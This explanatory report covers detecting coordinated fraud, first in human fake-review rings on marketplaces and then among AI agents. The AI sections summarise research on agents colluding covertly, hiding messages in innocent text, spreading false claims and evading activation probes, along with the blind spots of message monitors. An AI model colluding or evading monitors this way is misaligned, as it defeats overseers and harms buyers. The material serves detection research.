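Honest reviewers can also form dense blocks, because many of them review the same few bestsellers. A set of several popular products and the people who reviewed most of them could look denser than a ring. FRAUDAR therefore gives links to popular products less weight. A link to a product with x reviews counts as

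1 / log(x + 5),

so a link to a product with five reviews counts about four times as much as a link to one with 10,000. Christos Faloutsos, who co-wrote *FRAUDAR*, gives the reason in WESA's *CMU developed algorithm detects fake Twitter accounts, Yelp reviews*. A million people may follow the same few celebrities, but it is almost impossible for 1,000 people to choose exactly the same hundred accounts to follow.

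The weight depends on the product's popularity, not on how active the reviewer is. Otherwise, a fake account could reduce the weight of its fake reviews by writing many other reviews.

Hooi and colleagues first tested FRAUDAR on a sample of Amazon reviews, to which they added 200 fake accounts and 200 fake products. When the fake accounts reviewed at least eight of these products on average, FRAUDAR identified the accounts almost perfectly, with or without camouflage. But the ordinary accounts in the sample had reviewed only about one product each, so the fakes were easy to spot.

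FRAUDAR was also run on 2009 Twitter data covering 41.7 million users. It found a group of 4,031 accounts and a group of 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible links between the two groups present. Human judges then examined random samples from both groups without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had picked out.

| Accounts | Judged fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the dense block | 57% |
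| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Other accounts with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Other accounts chosen at random | 12% |

The block clearly contained more fraud than the rest of Twitter, and many of its members had advertised services that sell followers. But about half of the sampled accounts showed no clear sign of fraud, so suspending the whole block might have punished many innocent people. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that searching for density tends to flag innocent accounts.

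A ring with enough accounts can also lower its density. If 20 accounts each review one of the four products, split evenly, every product still gets five fake reviews, but the graph now has 20 links over 24 nodes. Its density is 0.8, the same as for the scattered honest reviewers. Group mining would miss this ring too, because no two accounts share three products.

*Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) describes a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo that used 3 million fake accounts to follow 20 customers. So few of the possible links between the accounts and the customers existed that the group looked almost as sparse as ordinary users. The paper finds that the fraud detector FRAUDAR is vulnerable to this tactic.

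Researchers still use density searches. *Dupin* (2025), a system for running them on very large networks, includes five measures that it describes as representative of fraud detection, one of which is FRAUDAR's. Another measure weights each link by an amount, such as the money in a transaction, and would suit a marketplace looking for sellers who fake purchases from each other. This shows what researchers are working on, but not which methods any marketplace uses.

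### Products known to have bought reviews

These three tests relied on people's judgement of which accounts were fake. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) had better evidence in *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, because they knew of Amazon products whose sellers had bought reviews. They linked products that shared reviewers and looked for tight clusters.

Sellers who recruit from the same Facebook groups hire many of the same reviewers, which connects their products even if the sellers have never met. To avoid this, a seller would have to find reviewers who don't work for anyone else, which would be slow and expensive. The Weibo tactic is therefore harder to copy where reviewers are real people who want to earn money from many sellers.

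*Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* describes its method as "highly accurate" in its abstract. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the researchers also applied it to Amazon's entire home and kitchen department, which had 65,000 products and 11 million reviews. It flagged about 1,500 products, or 2.3%. The researchers' own model then classified a large share of these as likely buyers of fake reviews.

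The 1,500 flags are less certain than the original cases, since nobody had seen those sellers buy reviews. False alarms are also hard to measure, because a seller whose product never appeared in the Facebook groups may still have bought reviews elsewhere. And a dishonest seller could hire these reviewers to praise a competitor's product, which would put that product in the cluster.

Amazon could run the same analysis on far more data, and it can also see payments, devices and deleted reviews, which outsiders can't. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside parties and regulators usually lack the data to audit claims about fake reviews. Around the time of the 2022 study, Amazon said it had more than 12,000 employees looking for fraud, according to RIT's *Saunders College professors co-author study on detecting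 fake Amazon reviews*. That figure is unaudited and doesn't show how much fraud those employees find.

### Test purchases and complaints

The signals so far show whether accounts are connected, but not whether the charger is any good. To find out, someone can make a test purchase, ordering the product under an ordinary name and comparing it with the listing. This can catch a misdescribed listing even if the seller is acting alone, and honest sellers hardly notice the test.

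The main drawback of test purchases is the cost of buying and examining each product. One purchase may miss a seller who cheats only some of the time. If one order in five contains a bad charger, three test purchases will all look fine about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Checking a claim such as "organic" may require a laboratory. A seller who recognises the investigator's address can also send a good unit.

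Buyers' complaints give a marketplace free product testing, but only after some buyers have lost money. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that the share of one-star reviews rose substantially after sellers stopped buying fake reviews, especially for newer products. Many of these one-star reviews focused on quality, apparently because buyers had believed the fake reviews and then found the products worse than they expected.

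Buyers don't complain about defects they never discover, and some don't report the ones they find, even though a warrant would pay them to. Competitors can also file false complaints, so a marketplace that suspends sellers after a few complaints lets dishonest sellers easily get honest ones suspended.

Test purchases and complaints do not show that sellers coordinated, since ten shops may have bought from the same careless factory. A marketplace has to combine this evidence with evidence about the accounts, such as common ownership or a shared set of reviewers.

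### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when rings are rare. Suppose 1% of a marketplace's 10,000 sellers belong to rings. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other sellers would flag 95 ring members and 198 sellers who don't belong to rings.

| | In a ring | Not in a ring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
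| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags, about a third, are correct, because there are so many honest sellers that 2% of them outnumber the whole ring. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of honest sellers.

Narrowing the search first makes flags much more reliable. Of the groups that Mukherjee and colleagues asked people to judge, 38% were fake. If the same detector examined a set with that share of fakes, about 97% of its flags would be correct. However, it would not catch any rings that the first search missed.

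A second check can also help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the marketplace examines the 293 flagged sellers again with such a method, and it is equally accurate. About 90 ring members and four honest sellers would still be flagged, so about 96% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the errors of different checks are often related. A family that runs three shops from home may use the same address, computer and bank account for all of them, and so fail three checks for a single innocent reason.

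### What happens after a flag

Because flags can be wrong, a marketplace can start with a response that does little harm. When SynchroTrap flagged accounts, Facebook sent them a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for a program) or a text message. It also undid the suspicious actions and sent uploaded content, such as photos, for automatic or manual checks.

Suspending accounts immediately would have punished many victims. When Facebook's staff examined malicious accounts involved in app installations, about 64% belonged to real people and had been taken over through malware or trickery. But a determined attacker can pass a challenge without much difficulty. Between 5% and 15% of the detected accounts were caught a second time, because somebody had passed the challenge and the account was then misused again.

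When a seller is flagged, staff can compare its ownership records, payments and reviewers with those of the other accounts, and order a test purchase. Their time is limited, so it makes sense to begin with the largest groups and the most harmful products. They should also look for innocent explanations, such as a shared supplier. Careful review can be slow. In a study by Mukherjee and colleagues, eight people needed about eight weeks to judge 2,431 groups of reviewers.

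Deleting suspicious reviews is a milder penalty than suspending the seller, and Amazon does this on a large scale. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews of products that had bought fake ones, and that the deletions seemed well targeted but came more than 100 days late on average. By then, the seller had profited. The number of new reviews per week had roughly doubled after the purchase, and sales improved for more than four weeks, although the boost to the average rating faded within two to four weeks.

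Amazon once deleted a large number of reviews in a short period, and sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions did not get the usual boost. By comparing these sellers with other buyers of fake reviews, the researchers showed that the fake reviews themselves increased sales. The comparison also suggests that deleting fake reviews promptly removes much of the reason to buy them.

Suspension stops a dishonest seller immediately but can ruin an honest one, particularly if the marketplace also withholds the seller's money. A ring may lose much less, because it can carry on with its other accounts or open new ones. Suspending the accounts one at a time also shows the ring's owner which ones the marketplace has noticed. It may therefore be better to wait until staff have identified all of the ring's accounts, but buyers keep losing money in the meantime.

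An appeal lets a suspended seller provide an innocent explanation, such as invoices from a common supplier or proof that two shops have different owners. EU law requires all but small platforms to give reasons for a suspension and to offer an appeal that a person helps decide. It is hard to choose how much to reveal, because a seller can't answer an accusation it doesn't understand, but a ring can use a detailed explanation to avoid detection next time. Facebook kept SynchroTrap's thresholds secret even in the published study.

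Successful appeals can also show a marketplace where its detector goes wrong, for example if many come from families or university towns. But they are only a rough guide to the detector's error rate, because some honest sellers never appeal and some dishonest ones win.

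## Methods tested for detecting collusion between AI agents

Marketplace operators mostly see only what human sellers' accounts do, but investigators of AI agents may also be able to read the agents' messages, or even examine the internal computations of the models they run on. Researchers have tested all three sources of evidence in simulations, although the agents were mostly dividing up office work or voting on committees rather than selling goods.

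### Measuring harm from actions

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, judge a team of agents by its results as well as its messages. In their main test, six agents divide up the tasks in a software project. The agents have different skills and free hours, so some divisions of the work are better than others, and the researchers can calculate the best one. A team's regret is how far it falls short of that:

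regret = best possible team score − actual team score.

In an invented example, three agents each choose one of three tasks and earn points for the team. If two agents choose the same task, the team loses 5 points.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent B | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent C | 2 | 7 | 6 |

The team does best when A takes task 1, B takes task 2 and C takes task 3, which earns 10 + 5 + 6 = 21 points. Suppose B and C secretly agree to take the tasks that earn them the most credit, task 1 and task 2. That leaves task 3 for A, and the team earns 3 + 6 + 7 = 16 points. Its regret is 21 − 16 = 5, or 24% of the best score.

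To see who benefited, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more credit it could have earned by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. In the example, A could have earned 10 points instead of 3, because the penalty for a duplicate falls on the team, so its regret is 7. B and C could not have done better, so their regret is zero. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average regret of those inside it, here 7 − 0 = 7. With the best division, the coalition advantage would have been 0 − 1 = −1, because B and C would each have given up a point for the team.

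Regret measures harm, but it doesn't show whether the agents communicated. B and C could have chosen the same tasks without talking, because each was trying to get the credit. A team can also do badly because its agents plan poorly. Detecting collusion therefore requires comparing the team's regret with that of similar agents that had no chance to collude.

A market of competing sellers also has no team score, but in the charger market the buyers' total gain could replace it. A buyer gains $4 from an accurately described good charger and loses $4 on a misdescribed one, so each misdescribed sale would add $8 to the regret. The regret would measure how much the sellers' lies cost buyers, but it would be the same whether ten sellers lied independently or had agreed to lie.

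### Collusion on paper

Nakamura and colleagues ran the software task with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The instructions were the same in both cases and did not hint that the pair should collude. An AI judge rated the messages from 0 to 5 for collusion. The first six models showed three different patterns when the pair had a channel.

| | The pair gained an advantage | The pair gained little or nothing |
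|---|---|---|
| The judge's rating rose | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini | Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| The judge's rating did not rise | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini | None |

Nakamura and colleagues call the Kimi pattern "collusion on paper" because the agents planned to collude but usually did not carry out their plans. In one exchange, a Kimi K2 Instruct agent told its partner that it had publicly claimed a task so that a colleague would switch to another. But the Kimi pairs gained little overall and passed up better options, even when they could choose their tasks first.

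GPT-4.1-mini showed the reverse pattern, with the pair's advantage rising by 18.5% while the judge saw little sign of collusion in the messages. An investigator who read only the messages would have missed this gain. However, the gain may not have come from collusion. Two agents with an extra channel can exchange more information and may simply plan better, and the experiment does not separate the effect of secrecy from that of more communication.

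An expanded test with 19 models supports the first pattern better than the second. With a private channel, the judge's rating rose by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), and by at least one point in two models. Nakamura and colleagues count 11 of the 19 models (58%) as colluding in their actions, but they count any increase in the pair's advantage, however small. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would show an increase by chance. The average increase in advantage across all models was also too small to distinguish from zero.

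The researchers then increased the number of runs for GPT-4.1-mini from 10 to 50. The pair's advantage rose by 2.18 points, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its first results were high, and the 50 runs appear to include those results, so the true effect is probably smaller. It is therefore plausible that agents can coordinate harmfully without a judge noticing, but the only evidence so far is one tentative example.

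The judge's ratings are also only roughly reliable. Three people rated 36 of the same transcripts, and their ratings put the transcripts in a fairly similar order to the judge's on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). On two more specific questions, about influencing or deceiving other agents, the correlation was only about 0.4. A smaller model used as the judge gave lower ratings.

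Reading messages can still prevent harm if the monitor can see the right ones. In another test, the pair had instructions to collude. An AI monitor read their private channel and reported any secret coordination to the whole team, and the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 runs.

### When the public messages contain too little

Monitors often have access only to agents' public messages. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested how much these messages reveal about collusion. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds, then voted for either the option the evidence supported or a worse one. In 1,000 runs, some agents had secret instructions to push for the worse option. The monitors had no access to these instructions or to the colluders' private channel.

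Mohsin and Rahman set each monitor to wrongly flag only 1% of runs without collusion. At that setting, two AI judges caught 10% and 25% of collusion attempts before the vote. More careful reading would not have helped much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the worse option before the vote. A program that knew which option every agent had argued for in each round caught none of these silent attempts and only 5% of attempts overall. Most of the silent attempts did not swing the colluders' own votes, so the missed cases did less harm than would be expected from their number.

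Agents can also hide meaning in ordinary text that looks innocent to everyone except the intended reader. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* with a card game in which two of the four players shared information this way. Without examples, Claude models that judged the conversations could not tell these games from honest ones. After seeing examples of collusion from a different task, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 dishonest games.

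### Looking inside the models

When a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Rose and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise collusion from these numbers. The probe gives each agent a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results.

The probe is trained on 50 committee scenarios from the NARCBench benchmark, covering subjects such as medicine and finance. In each scenario, two of the four agents collude. The detector combines the four agents' scores into one score for the group. It can take the highest score or subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

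Suppose the four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0. The highest score is 2.1, and the difference between the average of the top two and the average of the bottom two is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. If the second agent had scored only 0.3, the highest score would still be 2.1, but the difference would fall to 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Comparing the averages is therefore better at picking out a pair, but it assumes exactly two colluders, and an investigator of a real market would not know how many there were.

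Rose and colleagues report their results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Like Mukherjee and colleagues' scores for groups of reviewers, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two colluding groups score 5 and 2, and two honest groups score 3 and 1, the colluding group scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

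When Mohsin and Rahman reran the benchmark, the AUROC was 1.00 on the familiar committee tasks and 0.79 to 0.85 on new kinds of task, such as sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories. On the new tasks, with false alarms limited to 1%, the detector caught only 17 to 23% of the colluding groups. This detection rate is more relevant to an operator than the AUROC, because most groups in a real marketplace are honest.

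The probe did better on the card game. For each of the four models that Rose and colleagues tested, the best of five ways of combining the activations reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even though the probe was trained only on committee discussions. This is promising because the judges that read the conversations did poorly. However, the test had only 40 games, and no single way of combining the activations was best across all models and tasks, so an investigator would not know in advance which to use.

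The probes generalized only partly to simulations in which agents colluded without being told to. In one simulation, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive runs, so monitoring their messages would have revealed almost nothing.

Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on pairs studied by Shi, Zhang and Yang, whose agents had come to approve each other's work without checking it. The probe did no better than chance, while a program that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, because many of the agents had discussed the arrangement openly.

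### An instruction is not a decision

In NARCBench, every colluder has received an instruction to collude and no honest agent has. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused to collude.

Three probes were trained. One followed the method of Rose and colleagues, and another also learned from examples of agents that had refused to collude. The third learned from agents that had all received the same prompt and could decide whether to collude. The table shows how many collusion attempts each probe caught before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its AUROC for distinguishing colluders from agents that had refused.

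| Probe | Attempts caught | AUROC | AUROC with the instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Rose and colleagues | 6% | 0.46 | Not reported |
| Also trained on refusals | 86% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents' own decisions | 45% at best | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers at all. The probe trained on refusals seemed to work very well until Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. Most of its success had come from the instruction, which included a note to refusers that they had declined. The third probe detected some trace of the decision itself, but it missed more than half of the collusion attempts, and more training examples did not help.

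Honest cooperation also sets off these detectors. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published method that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents using a private channel for honest purposes. A marketplace that relied on it could punish sellers for discussing a delivery problem.

A probe that recognises a dishonest goal could still be useful when the goal doesn't appear in the prompt, for example if a vendor trains its selling agent to exaggerate and then rents it to several shops. Mohsin and Rahman tested a similar case by training some agents to collude without mentioning collusion in any prompt. The probe that had learned from refusals ranked these agents above honestly trained ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). But at its original alarm threshold it also flagged 21% of the honest groups, so the threshold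 would need adjusting for each new market. The probe might also have been detecting something other than the collusive goal, such as the style of the replies the agents had learned from.

Agents can make detection harder if they know about the probe monitoring them. The share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when agents were warned that their internal activity was being read, and to 55% when colluders were also told to evade the probe. Adjusting the alarm setting recovered much of this loss. However, the agents were not trained to evade the probe, and such training might be more effective than warnings and instructions.

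The biggest practical obstacle is that these detectors need access to every agent's activations. A marketplace cannot read the activations of a model that a seller rents from another company. The model's developer could, but only for its own customers. If the colluding agents used models from three developers, all three would have to cooperate.

### Which marketplace signals still work

The methods that marketplaces use against rings of colluding human sellers may work differently on AI sellers. There appears to be no published test of this, so what follows is based on reasoning except where it describes an experiment.

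Text matching is likely to lose the most accuracy, because AI agents can reword a listing with almost no effort. Similar wording would also be poor evidence of collusion, because honest shops that use the same model may get similar descriptions.

The same problem affects timing. Honest agents that check a price feed every hour, or respond to the same announcement, could change their listings within seconds of one another. A program that links accounts that act at the same time might group them all together. Many agents also run in the same few data centres, so a shared internet address may show only that two sellers have the same supplier.

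Recruiting new people takes time and money, so human fake-review rings reuse the same reviewers, and this overlap exposes them. An AI agent can write any number of reviews, and a ring that controls enough accounts could use each account only once. If the marketplace accepted only verified purchases, the ring would still have to pay for the products and have them delivered. Payment and delivery records should therefore remain useful for detection longer than patterns in the reviews.

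Ownership records can still reveal that one party runs ten accounts. But relying on them could wrongly clear sellers who didn't know their agents had made an agreement. A human seller usually knows about a deal they have made with a rival, but an agent's owner may never have read its messages.

Test purchases should work as well as before, because the quality of a charger does not depend on who wrote the listing. Nakamura and colleagues found some experimental support for checking claims directly. In a meeting-scheduling task, agents spread false claims that a colleague was unavailable, and other agents believed them in 8 of 40 cases. When everyone could see a reliable record of the colleague's availability, nobody believed the claims, even though the dishonest agents kept repeating them.

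AI agents can also leave evidence that human rings rarely leave. An owner or vendor may have a complete log of an agent's instructions, messages and payments, and an instruction to mislead buyers would be much easier to find there than in the agent's public listings. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a simple word-counting program with access to the agents' instructions and private messages caught 49% of attempts, compared with 20% for a similar program that had access only to public messages.

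A marketplace would first need the right to see these logs, which may contain trade secrets such as the lowest price a seller will accept. Owners could delete the logs, and the logs may omit messages sent through unexpected systems, like the one agents used in the Hugging Face incident. A marketplace could require sellers to keep logs and disclose them when an investigation begins, but it would still have to check that they were complete.

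### Separating contact from likeness

Two AI sellers that run on the same model may make the same false claim whether or not they have communicated, so researchers can't tell from the listings alone whether they did. Researchers can let the sellers communicate in some runs, prevent it in others, and compare the results.

Under Rose and colleagues' strictest definition of collusion, agents collude only if removing some message between them would have stopped the harmful action. In practice, the researchers drop this condition because testing it requires rerunning the agents without the message, which they plan to do in future work.

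A marketplace experiment could run the same sellers, with the same products, under three conditions. In the first, the sellers can message each other over an open channel. In the second, the channel is closed from the start, because an agreement made over an open channel can persist after it closes. In the third, the sellers receive shuffled messages, which are real messages from the same round of other markets with the names changed to fit. They read as much seller talk as in the first condition but learn nothing about their own rivals' plans. The sellers should have the same view of public listings in all three conditions.

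| Why sellers make the same claim | Channel closed | Messages shuffled | Channel open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tends to make it | Matches | Matches as often | Matches as often |
| Messages spread a generally useful tactic | Matches less | Matches more | Matches more |
| These particular sellers agreed on it | Matches less | Matches less | Matches more |
| One party controls them all | Matches | Matches as often | Matches as often |

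Suppose the sellers can falsely describe a charger as either "safety-tested" or "made from recycled materials", and both claims are equally profitable. If each seller independently chooses "safety-tested" 80% of the time, two sellers will make the same claim 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An investigator who expected independent sellers to match only half the time would wrongly infer coordination.

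Suppose sellers match in 68% of pairs with the channel closed, 70% with shuffled messages and 95% with the channel open. The 25-point gap between shuffled messages and the open channel would be good evidence that sellers were responding to their own rivals' messages. The 2-point gap between the closed channel and shuffled messages might be chance, or a small effect of reading other sellers' messages in general.

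When the messages are shuffled, each of the ten sellers should receive them from a different market, because sellers who all saw the same proposal could follow it and match anyway. The proposals should also vary between markets. If sellers on one model always suggest "safety-tested", a message from another market will be as useful for coordinating as one from a real rival. The researchers could avoid this by having one seller in each market propose a randomly chosen claim at the start. The experiment would then test whether sellers follow a proposal, not whether they come up with one.

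The comparison would also need many runs, because sellers in the same market influence each other, so they aren't independent observations. Nakamura and colleagues found that ten runs per model were too few to establish an effect on any one model's actions. Separate runs in which the sellers use different models would show whether the result depends on the sellers being copies of one another.

Only part of this design has been tried. Nakamura and colleagues compared an open private channel with none, but they did not shuffle the messages. Vaid and Cahyono changed what agents saw or remembered in other tasks, so the method is practical in a simulation. It would be much harder to use on a live marketplace, where the operator controls neither the agents nor all of their channels.

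With complete logs, an investigator might be able to run a smaller version of the test after a real incident. The investigator could restart a seller's agent from the moment before it read a suspicious message, then run it 20 times with the message and 20 times without. If the agent made the false claim in 18 of the runs with the message and 6 of the runs without it, the message probably influenced the agent. This would require the same version of the model and everything the agent had seen up to that point, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.
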